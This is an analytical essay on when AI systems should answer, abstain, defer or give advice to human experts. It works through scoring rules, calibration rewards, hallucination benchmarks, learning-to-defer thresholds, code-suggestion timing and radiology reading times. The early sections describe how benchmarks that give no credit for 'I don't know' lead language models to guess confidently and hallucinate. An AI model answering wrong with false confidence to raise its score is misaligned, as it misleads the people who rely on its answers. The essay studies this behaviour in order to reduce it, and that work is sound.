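A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", so its training largely determines when it does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

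Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning a point and can't lose one, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. In Chow's terms, these benchmarks set the penalty for a rejection at 1, the same as for an error, and with those penalties a system should never reject.

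Kalai and colleagues propose a different score, which depends on a confidence target *t* between 0 and 1:

- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*) = 1/(1 − *t*) points. Chow's *c* is the first loss divided by the second, or 1 − *t*. The model should therefore answer when its chance of error is below 1 − *t*, that is, when its confidence is above *t*.

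With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points and *c* is 0.25. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At a confidence of 0.8, answering earns an expected 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 0.7, answering earns an expected 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The hospital that set *c* at 0.2 for a rejection would need *t* = 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points.

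Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence target and the penalty for a wrong answer. They accept that the penalty can't match the real harm of an error, which varies between uses. Stating it at least specifies the trade-off the examiner wants, and lets the examiner ask the same questions at several targets. As the target rises, a model that uses its uncertainty well should abstain more, and the answers it still gives should be right more often.

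### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Many language models now learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and receive a reward for good answers. The reward works like an exam score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward based only on whether the answer is right doesn't discourage guessing and often makes the model's calibration worse.

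A developer could use Kalai's score as the reward, which would build one threshold into the model, much as joint training does for a classifier. Damani and colleagues instead train the model to give both an answer and a numerical confidence. They add a Brier score to the reward for a right answer, which penalizes the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

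Because the penalty uses the squared difference, the model minimizes its average loss by reporting its actual chance of being right. Suppose its answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 1, its loss is 0 when right and 1 when wrong, an average of 0.3. If it reports 0.7, its loss is 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.21, and no other confidence gives a lower average. The model always gives its best guess, but whoever uses it can apply a threshold to the confidence and change that threshold later without retraining. The paper reports that this training improves both accuracy and calibration.

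### How often leading models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on many subjects that lets models abstain. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On an updated version in October 2026, the best score was 54.

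The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. The rates vary widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives even higher rates for OpenAI's next models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

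The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of its answers are wrong. For three of the models, we can estimate the selective risk from the published figures. Argon got 48% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on 4% of the other 52%, so about 2% of all its responses were wrong. The table gives the results per 100 questions and the scores the same responses would earn if a wrong answer lost 3 points (*t* = 0.75) or 9 points (*t* = 0.9).

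| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% | 48 | 13 | −91 |

With no penalty for errors, Claude Opus 5.5 would come first because it gets the most questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads when a wrong answer loses one point or three, and Gemini 4 Argon leads when it loses nine. The best model therefore depends on the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error, as the best classifier does. The comparison slightly disadvantages Claude Opus 5.5, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned a heavier penalty.

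A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much, since a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A capable model should not aim for zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5, and some of those answers will be wrong even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

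AA-Omniscience scores the model alone, and risk-coverage curves and guarantees on selective risk also describe only the model. Gemini 4 Argon's 50 abstentions each score zero, whether the person asking could have answered in a second or would have needed an hour. A wrong answer lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score by the same amount whether any expert would spot the mistake at once or would give up a correct opinion because of it.

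## Changing the rule for an advisor whose contradictions cost effort

Chow's rule uses a single penalty, *c*, for a rejection. When an expert works with the AI, that penalty depends on the expert's accuracy and effort, so the designer has to calculate it from both. For both deferral and advice, the designer counts a wrong final decision as a loss of 1, converts the expert's time to the same unit, and compares the expected loss with and without the AI's answer.

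### When the AI's silence gives a human more work

Under deferral, the AI's answer is final, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. If the AI defers, the human is wrong with probability 1 − *e* and also spends the solving cost λ, for an expected loss of 1 − *e* + λ. The AI should therefore answer when

*p* ≥ *e* − λ

This is still Chow's rule, with *c* = 1 − *e* + λ. Suppose the specialist is right 90% of the time and takes ten minutes to read a scan, which we count as a tenth of the loss from a wrong decision (λ = 0.1). Deferring then has an expected loss of 0.2, and the AI should answer when its confidence is at least 0.8. If the reading takes thirty minutes, λ is 0.3 and the threshold falls to 0.6, so the AI should answer more often when deferring would make more work for the human.

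At a λ of 0.4 or more the threshold is 0.5 or less, and the AI should answer every yes/no question, even by guessing.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* allows for a penalty like λ that varies from case to case, but most of its analysis omits it. Without the penalty, the AI should answer whenever it is more likely than the expert to be right.

The *e* in the formula is the human's accuracy on the scan in question, which may be far from 90%. Consider two scans, with λ at 0.1:

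- On the first, the AI's confidence is 0.6, but the image is so poor that the specialist would do no better than a coin toss. Answering has an expected loss of 0.4 and deferring 0.6, so the AI should answer.
- On the second, the AI's confidence is 0.8, but the specialist sees this condition every day and is right 99% of the time. Answering has an expected loss of 0.2 and deferring 0.11, so the AI should defer.

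A single confidence threshold can't produce both decisions, because any threshold that defers the second scan also defers the first. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyse the same problem for cascades, in which one model passes difficult cases to another that uses more compute. They prove that the first model should pass a case on only if the second model's advantage in accuracy exceeds the penalty for running it. The first model's confidence alone is enough if it ranks the cases in the same order as the first model's advantage over the second, as it does when the second model is equally accurate on every case. Confidence alone can fail badly when the second model does well on only some kinds of case.

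Chow's rule also fails on cases that nobody can judge reliably. When a scan is ambiguous, the AI's confidence is low, but a specialist looking at the same image will be guessing too. Deferring the scan wastes the specialist's time unless the specialist can order another test.

Small mistakes in the threshold matter little because, as Jitkrittum and colleagues' analysis implies, the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between *p* and *e* − λ. If the right threshold is 0.8 and the AI defers a scan at 0.82, the expected loss is only 0.02 of a wrong decision. Misjudging a specialist's accuracy by 30 percentage points is much more serious, and a designer may have no way to avoid it. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the program that assigns the cases has to identify where the human is better, and that it can't fully do this when the human uses information it can't observe. For example, a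 doctor who has examined the patient may be nearly certain about a scan that the AI rates as almost impossible to judge.

### When the user decides whether to rely on the answer

The same threshold applies when an AI advisor gives its answer before the expert starts work, except that the expert is the one who applies it. In the model by Bansal and colleagues, a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points, where β is at least 1. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, while solving the task personally costs λ points, whether or not the result is right. The user does best to accept when

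*p* − β(1 − *p*) ≥ *e* − β(1 − *e*) − λ

which simplifies to *p* ≥ *e* − λ/(1 + β).

A wrong decision scores 1 + β points less than a right one, so dividing the effort in points by 1 + β expresses it as a fraction of a wrong decision. This again gives the deferral threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the user is always right, the effort of solving subtracts half a point and β is 1, so the user accepts at a confidence of 0.75 or more. If β were 9, the threshold would rise to 0.95, because the same effort would be small compared with the harm of a mistake.

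The model assumes that the user is equally accurate on every case, treats the AI's confidence as accurate and always picks the option with the higher expected score. Under these assumptions, abstaining does not raise the expected score, because the user already ignores any answer whose confidence is below the threshold.

Abstention becomes useful when the user's threshold is wrong from the hospital's point of view. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who bear the effort of a task while their employer cares mainly about the outcome. Suppose λ is 0.1 for the hospital, but a tired specialist behaves as if it were 0.3. The hospital wants the specialist to rely on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, but the specialist relies on anything above 0.6. At a confidence of 0.7, accepting the answer has an expected loss of 0.3, whereas reading the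 scan has an expected loss of 0.2 for the hospital. The hospital should have the AI withhold answers between 0.6 and 0.8, since the specialist would otherwise accept them.

Huang and colleagues also let the worker check an answer before accepting it, and redo the task if the check finds an error. A small difference in the worker's ability to catch errors can then change the best choice. Suppose *e* is 0.9, λ is 0.3, the AI's confidence is 0.7 and a check adds 0.05 to the loss. Catching an error replaces a certain loss of 1 with an expected loss of 0.4, which saves 0.6. Since the chance of an error is 0.3, checking is worthwhile only for someone who catches at least 28% of errors. A specialist who catches 30% should check every such answer, and one who catches 25% should accept them all unchecked, so the hospital would see only one of two almost equally skilled specialists supervising the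 AI.

### When a contradiction makes the expert reconsider

In the expert-first order, the specialist has already read the scan, so the effort of solving is the same whatever the AI does, and λ drops out of the comparison. If the AI contradicts the specialist's judgment, the specialist spends effort α reconsidering and then adopts the AI's recommendation with probability *r*.

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* introduced this cost into the training of advisors. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022) point out that methods for deferral can ignore both α and *r*, because there the human never has to respond to an AI recommendation. The same three researchers give a fuller formula in *The Value of AI Advice*. For one contradiction, Wolczynski and colleagues add up:

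- the loss from the AI's recommendation, multiplied by the chance that the expert adopts it;
- the loss from the expert's own judgment, multiplied by the chance that the expert keeps it;
- the reconciliation cost α.

If the AI agrees or is silent, the loss is only that of the expert's own judgment. The total team loss is the average loss over all cases.

Let *q* be the probability that the advice is right, given that it contradicts the expert. With a yes/no question, exactly one of the two is right, so *q* is also the probability that the expert is wrong. The expected losses are:

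without the advice: *q*

with the advice: *r*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)*q* + α

Subtracting the second from the first gives *r*(2*q* − 1) − α. The advice is therefore worth giving only if

*r*(2*q* − 1) > α

The term 2*q* − 1 is the chance that the advice corrects an error minus the chance that it introduces one. Either can happen only if the expert adopts the advice, so *r* multiplies the difference, but the expert spends α whether or not they adopt it.

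Dividing by *r* and rearranging shows that advice is worth giving only when *q* exceeds 1/2 + α/(2*r*). If α is 0.1, an expert who adopts half of all contradicting recommendations should receive only those with a better than 60% chance of being right. For an expert who adopts a fifth of them, the threshold is 75%. For one who adopts a tenth, no advice is worth giving, because even a recommendation that is certain to be right would correct only a tenth of an error on average, and the effort of reconsidering would cancel that benefit.

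Under this formula, an advisor can stay silent when a specialist most needs correcting. According to the 2022 paper, people are less likely to accept contradicting advice when they are confident in their own judgment, and their confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose a specialist is sure of a diagnosis that has a 90% chance of being wrong, and there is only a 10% chance that advice would change their mind. The expected benefit of the advice is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which is less than an α of 0.1, so the advisor withholds it.

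How often that happens depends on the size of α. The running example counts a wrong decision as 100 minutes of the specialist's time. If the hospital counted it as 100 hours, five minutes of reconsideration would give an α of about 0.0008. Advice with a 90% chance of being right would then be worth giving even if the expert had only a 1% chance of adopting it. When mistakes are very serious, the time spent on a single contradiction is rarely enough on its own to justify withholding advice.

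The formula assumes that agreement takes the specialist no effort, which is nearly true in the example. If the specialist takes three seconds to read each of the AI's 800 answers, that adds 40 minutes, equivalent to 0.4 of a wrong decision, compared with 400 minutes for the 80 contradictions.

Of those 80 contradictions, the AI is right in 50 and the specialist in 30, and α is 0.05. If the specialist adopts half the recommendations regardless of whether they are right, the advice corrects 25 errors and introduces 15. That leaves 90 wrong decisions, and the time spent on the contradictions adds 80 × 0.05 = 4, for a total team loss of 94. The specialist working alone has a loss of 100, so the value added by selective advice is 6.

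Now suppose the AI can separate the contradictions into 50 strong ones, of which 40 are right, and 30 weak ones, of which 10 are right. If it withholds the weak ones, its advice corrects 20 errors and introduces 5, and the time it takes counts as 2.5 wrong decisions. The value added rises to 12.5. Most of the improvement comes from better decisions, because the weak contradictions would have introduced 10 errors and corrected 5. The rest comes from the time saved.

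In operation, the 2022 method simply gave advice whenever one of its learned rules applied to a case and the expert had at least a 50% chance of accepting the advice. The later formula shows why acceptance alone is a poor test. With an α of 0.1, advice that is 90% likely to be right is worth giving to someone who has a 40% chance of accepting it, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than α. Advice that is 52% likely to be right isn't worth giving even if the expert would almost certainly accept it. The 2024 method instead compares the two expected losses.

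### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

*The Value of AI Advice* allows the two kinds of error to have different losses. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 3 and a false alarm a loss of 1, with α = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5.

If the specialist has answered "no" and the AI would answer "yes", adopting good advice avoids a loss of 3 and adopting bad advice causes a loss of 1. The advice is worth giving if *r*(3*q* − (1 − *q*)) exceeds α, so *q* must exceed 0.3. If the specialist has answered "yes" and the AI would answer "no", the two losses are swapped and *q* must exceed 0.8.

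The AI should therefore question a "no" even when the specialist is probably right, but question a "yes" only when it has strong grounds. If it applied the same standard to both, it would warn too rarely about missed disease and too often about false alarms.

### When the expert can tell good advice from bad

So far, the expert has been equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice. In practice, a specialist who looks at the scan again may see a nodule that the AI has correctly pointed out, or recognise that the AI has mistaken a blood vessel for one. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the expert adopts a contradicting recommendation that is right, and *r*₀ the chance if it is wrong. The condition becomes

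*q·r*₁ − (1 − *q*)*·r*₀ > α

With an α of 0.1, an expert who adopts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice benefits from any contradiction with a *q* above 0.3. Because the expert rejects most of the wrong advice, even a contradiction that is more likely wrong than right can help. If the expert instead adopts 40% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, perhaps because the AI's mistakes look convincing, *q* has to exceed 0.7. The threshold was 0.6 when the expert adopted half of each.

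A designer who knows only the overall acceptance rate can't tell which kind of expert the hospital has. If half the contradictions are right, each of the three experts adopts half of them. The designer could therefore choose a threshold that is far too strict or far too lenient. To find *r*₁ and *r*₀ separately, someone has to record both whether each recommendation was right and whether the expert adopted it.

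### Two cases where Chow's rule gives the wrong answer

Suppose a hospital sets *c* at 0.3 and applies Chow's rule directly to an expert-first advisor, so that the AI gives its answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.7. To find *q*, assume for now that the AI and the expert make their errors independently. The AI is right and the expert wrong with probability *p*(1 − *e*), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − *p*)*e*, so

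*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) / [*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*]

In the first case, the AI's confidence is 0.8 and the expert is right 90% of the time. Under Chow's rule, the AI should answer. In 1,000 such scans, the AI would be right and the expert wrong on 80, and the expert right and the AI wrong on 180. The AI is therefore right in 80 of 260 contradictions, so *q* is about 0.31. If the expert adopts half the recommendations, the advice corrects 40 errors and introduces 90, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 150, not counting the expert's time. The AI should have stayed silent, because its advice matters only when it contradicts the more accurate expert, and in those cases it is right less often than its overall confidence of 0.8 suggests.

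In the second case, the AI's confidence is 0.65, so it would reject under Chow's rule. But these scans are difficult, and the expert is right on only 60% of them. The AI is right in 260 of 470 contradictions, so *q* is about 0.55. If the expert adopts 80% of the recommendations and α is 0.02, the expected benefit of each contradiction is 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.09, which is well above α. Over 1,000 scans, the advice corrects 208 errors and introduces 168, for a net gain of 40 right decisions. The time spent on the contradictions counts as only about 9 wrong decisions.

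Neither result depends on the assumption about independent errors. The scans that both get right, or both get wrong, make no difference to which of the two is more accurate. The number of contradictions in which the AI is right, minus the number in which the expert is right, therefore always equals the difference in their total right answers. If *d* is the probability of a contradiction, the condition for giving advice becomes

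*r*(*p* − *e*) > α*d*

In the first case, *p* is below *e*, so the left side is negative and advice does harm whatever the pattern of errors. In the second, the left side is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which is more than the right side because that can't exceed 0.02. The AI can decide whether to give advice from *p*, *e* and *d* alone, without knowing what the expert has concluded about the scan, because its advice changes nothing if they agree.

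The first result depends on the expert being equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice. If the expert adopts 80% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones, the same advice corrects 64 errors and introduces 18. With an α of 0.1, the 260 contradictions count as 26 wrong decisions, and the advice still adds value. A less accurate AI can therefore help a more accurate expert, but only if the expert is good at recognising the AI's mistakes.

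### When a fixed confidence threshold still works

If *e*, *r* and α are the same for every case, *q* rises with *p*, so the AI can still use a single confidence threshold. To set it, the designer has to work out the required *q* and convert it to a confidence. If the AI's and the expert's errors are independent, the conversion is easiest in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The AI's odds must exceed the expert's odds multiplied by the odds for the required *q*.

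An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and a required *q* of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. The AI therefore needs odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, or a confidence of about 0.93. The table gives the threshold for other experts when α is 0.1.

| Expert accuracy | No cost for a contradiction | Expert adopts 50% | Expert adopts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
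| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because a blurred scan is hard for everyone. Nalisnick and colleagues examine a method for combining human and AI predictions that makes a similar assumption, and find that its results become less calibrated as the AI approaches the best possible classifier. However, the assumption hardly affects the threshold. For the expert who is right 90% of the time and adopts half the recommendations, the threshold is between 0.90 and 0.933 under any pattern of errors, from complete overlap to none.

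The designer could call 0.07 the new *c*, since the AI now gives its advice when its chance of error is below about 0.07. But this number is no longer the penalty for withholding advice, and it falls rather than rises when effort is given more weight. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the deferral threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. Raising α by the same amount, for the expert in the example, raises the required *q* to 0.8 and the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97. A designer who knows only that the specialists are short of time can't tell whether the AI should give advice more often or less. That depends on whether the specialists must read the scan themselves when the AI is silent, or have already read it and would spend more time on it if the AI contradicted them.

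In real work, *e*, *r* and α all vary. An expert's accuracy may fall over a long shift, for example. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) bases deferral on both the case and how much work the human has already done. If a specialist's accuracy drops from 90% in the morning to 80% in the evening and λ stays at 0.1, the deferral threshold should fall from 0.8 to 0.7. For an expert-first advisor, with *r* at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the threshold should fall from 0.93 to 0.86. In both arrangements, a tired expert should get more answers from the AI. If tiredness also raises α, however, that is a reason for the expert-first advisor to say less.

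The acceptance probability may depend on the threshold. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski and colleagues had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random. The advice was equally good in both groups. Self-described experts accepted more of it when the AI sometimes abstained, while other participants tended to accept less. When the AI always gave advice, the self-described experts also became less willing to accept it over time, apparently because evaluating it was tiring.

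If specialists react in the same way, each contradiction makes them less willing to listen to the next, and α should include that loss as well as the minutes spent. In the example with 50 strong contradictions, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 would avoid another three wrong decisions, which matters more than all the time spent on those contradictions. This could justify withholding weak advice even in a hospital where a few minutes matter very little compared with a wrong diagnosis. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, since its "experts" were people who rated their own financial knowledge highly, and radiologists may react differently.

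### When the advice arrives before the work

Programmers often see a code assistant's suggestion while they are still deciding what to write. The assistant shows a few lines in grey, and the programmer accepts them with one key or keeps typing. The suggestion can save the effort of writing the code, but reading it takes effort even if it turns out to be useless.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft worked out the general rule for such interruptions in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Offering it could be wanted or unwanted, and so could doing nothing, which gives four outcomes, each with its own value to the user. The program should act when the probability exceeds

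cost of an unwanted offer / (cost of an unwanted offer + benefit of a wanted one)

If an unwanted offer wastes 1 second of the user's time and a wanted one saves 4 seconds, the threshold is 0.2. If the user is concentrating on something else and the interruption wastes 4 seconds, the threshold rises to 0.5. Horvitz adds that a user in a hurry suffers more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

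LookOut could also ask before acting. Suppose that acting saves 4 seconds if the user wants the action and wastes 4 if not, while asking saves 3 or wastes 1. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act if it is higher. Asking is best in the middle range because an unwanted question wastes less time than an unwanted action.

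Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, build on this work to decide when GitHub Copilot, a widely used code assistant, should show its suggestions. They measure everything in the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if the chance that the programmer accepts it exceeds

(verification time + latency) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

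Latency is the time the programmer spends waiting for the suggestion to appear. Suppose the programmer waits one second and takes four to read the suggestion. Accepting it leaves ten seconds of editing, and rejecting it leaves thirty seconds of writing. The threshold is the five seconds spent waiting and reading divided by the twenty seconds that acceptance saves, or 5/20 = 0.25. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the task takes an average of 27 seconds with the suggestion and 30 without it. At a 10% chance, it takes an average of 33 seconds with the suggestion.

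In this formula, more effort can either lower or raise the threshold. If the code would take sixty seconds to write instead of thirty, the threshold falls to 0.1, just as a higher λ lowers the threshold for deferral. If reading the suggestion takes nine seconds instead of four, the threshold rises to 0.5, just as a higher α raises the threshold for an expert-first advisor.

Mozannar and colleagues assume that a rejected suggestion does not affect the writing that follows. Dropping this assumption changes the threshold they derive. If the programmer gets an idea from the rejected suggestion and writes the code in 28 seconds instead of 30, the threshold in the example drops from 0.25 to 0.17. If the suggestion breaks the programmer's concentration and the writing takes 34 seconds, the threshold rises to 0.38.

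The right threshold also varies from one suggestion to the next, and the times that determine it are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues therefore propose a constant threshold that is low enough for every situation. If the correct value ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, hiding only suggestions with less than a 10% chance of acceptance never hides a useful one, but it still shows many that waste time.

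Cursor, a code editor with a similar feature, builds the threshold into training. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a model could receive a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

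An average acceptance rate doesn't show whether a tool has the right threshold. JetBrains, which makes programming software, reports in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) that users accept about 30% of the suggestions they see. If half of a tool's suggestions had a 50% chance of acceptance and the other half had 10%, the average would also be 30%. With a threshold of 25%, the tool should hide the suggestions with a 10% chance.

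Repeated suggestions are an obvious group to hide, because a programmer who has ignored a suggestion once will probably ignore it again but may still have to read it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 22%, with no change to the model. An expert-first advisor has the same problem if it repeats a recommendation that the specialist has considered and rejected, since *r* is now close to zero and the specialist may spend α again.

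Acceptance is also a weaker sign of success in programming than the formula implies. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* notes that developers often accept code and put off checking it. If one accepted suggestion in ten contains a bug that takes 100 seconds to fix, each acceptance adds an average of ten seconds of work. Adding those seconds to the editing time in the example raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. A tool that counts only the seconds before the programmer moves on would wrongly show suggestions with a chance of acceptance between 0.25 and 0.5, and this error would not appear in its acceptance figures.

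## Measuring what advice and silence cost the expert

The reconciliation cost α and the solving cost λ are each the value of the expert's time divided by the harm of one wrong decision. A hospital can measure the time with a stopwatch or a computer log. The harm is a matter of judgment, and it can change the result far more than the time can.

### Turning minutes into α and λ

Suppose a specialist takes four minutes to weigh a contradiction, and the hospital values that time at 2 euros a minute. Each contradiction then costs 8 euros. If a wrong decision costs 400 euros, α is 8/400, or 0.02. If it costs 80 euros, α is 0.1. When the expert adopts half of all contradicting recommendations, the advisor needs a 52% chance of being right to justify a contradiction in the first case and a 60% chance in the second.

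The conversion for λ is the same. A ten-minute reading costs 20 euros, so λ is 0.05 if a wrong decision costs 400 euros and 0.25 if it costs 80.

Doctors may find it easier to say how many contradictions a specialist should be willing to weigh to prevent one wrong decision than to assign a value to the harm of a missed tumour, which many would refuse to do. That number is 1/α in the loss formula that Wolczynski and colleagues use, so an answer of fifty means α is 0.02 and an answer of ten means α is 0.1.

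A hospital can also infer the relative harm of different errors from its doctors' decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, gave a probability for each possible disease, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. A doctor who wants to minimize harm should recommend treatment or follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The median ratio implied by the radiologists' decisions was about one half, which means acting when the probability of disease exceeds about a third. This ratio reflects the radiologists' own weighting of the errors, and patients might prefer a different one.

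Agarwal and colleagues priced a reading at $10, roughly what they paid per patient, and worked out the best division of labour for a range of possible dollar costs of a missed diagnosis. At $100 per missed diagnosis, λ would be 0.1. At $100,000 it would be 0.0001, and saving a reading would almost never justify even a slightly higher chance of error. However, wages can understate the value of specialists' time when a department has more scans than they can read, because time spent on one patient is taken from another.

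### What radiologists do with a contradiction

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate a child's age from the bones of the hand. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgment, and the tools gave no reasons. In all three departments this left the radiologists less certain than before.

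The lung-cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They had developed ways of questioning a result, such as going back to the image to work out what the tool might have picked up. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they did not use the results in their final decisions.

This makes a short reconciliation time hard to interpret. A specialist who resolves contradictions in ten seconds may be efficient or may be ignoring them. In the second case α is tiny, but the acceptance probability *r* is close to zero, so the advice is still worthless. A hospital therefore has to measure α and *r* in the same people at the same time. If it later persuades its radiologists to take the advice seriously, both will probably rise.

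Researchers can measure reconciliation time by having the AI withhold a random half of the contradictions it would otherwise show. Suppose specialists spend another 30 seconds on a scan after their first judgment when the AI withholds the contradiction, and four and a half minutes when the AI shows it. The difference of four minutes is the reconciliation time, because chance alone decided which scans got the advice. Comparing contradicted cases with the rest would give the wrong answer, because contradictions tend to occur on difficult scans, which take longer anyway.

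### Reading times with and without AI

Published experiments mostly report the average time per case, combining cases where the advice agrees with the expert and cases where it contradicts the expert. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient. When the screen also showed the AI's probabilities for various diseases, they took about 4% longer.

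Other experiments found large time savings. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists judged from a scan taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would light up with the dye, and an AI's prediction cut their time by a third. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) and *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) each tested a system that drafts the report for the radiologist to correct, and both found that it roughly halved the time for a case, including the writing.

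| Task | What the AI provides | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Agarwal and colleagues) | Probabilities of disease | About 2.8 minutes | 4% longer |
| Brain tumour scans | A prediction | 45.6 seconds | 30.6 seconds |
| Abnormal chest X-rays | Reasoning and a draft report | About 5.5 minutes | About 2.5 minutes |
| CT scans | Reasoning and a draft report | 26.25 minutes | 13.13 minutes |

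The AI saves the most time when it does part of the work that the radiologist would otherwise have to do. Withholding the CT system's draft would add 13 minutes to the radiologist's work on a case, while withholding the chest X-ray system's probabilities in Agarwal's experiment would save the radiologist about seven seconds. So how withholding advice affects the radiologist's time depends on what the AI stops providing, even when the specialist and the type of image stay the same.

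None of these figures is an estimate of α. An average of seven extra seconds per patient is compatible with very different times per contradiction. If the AI contradicted the radiologist on one case in ten and agreement added no time, each contradiction would have added about 70 seconds. If each agreement instead saved five seconds, because the radiologist stopped looking sooner, each contradiction would have added 115 seconds. The AI's output was also on the screen from the start, so there was no separate moment at which the radiologist reopened a finished judgment.

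The experiment also shows that the time spent on a decision can reveal little about its accuracy. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and their stated probabilities moved towards its own. Advice helped when the radiologist was unsure but did harm when the radiologist was already confident that a disease was absent. These effects cancelled out, so the hospital would have spent 4% more time on average with no average gain in accuracy.

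### Why the cost of a single case is hard to predict

An advisor could improve on a single α if it could predict how long each piece of advice would take to weigh. Mozannar and colleagues tried this for GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, but their best model explained 13% of the variation in checking time (R² = 0.13). Its typical error was only about 7% smaller than that from always predicting the average time. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict, so they settled for a threshold on the chance of acceptance.

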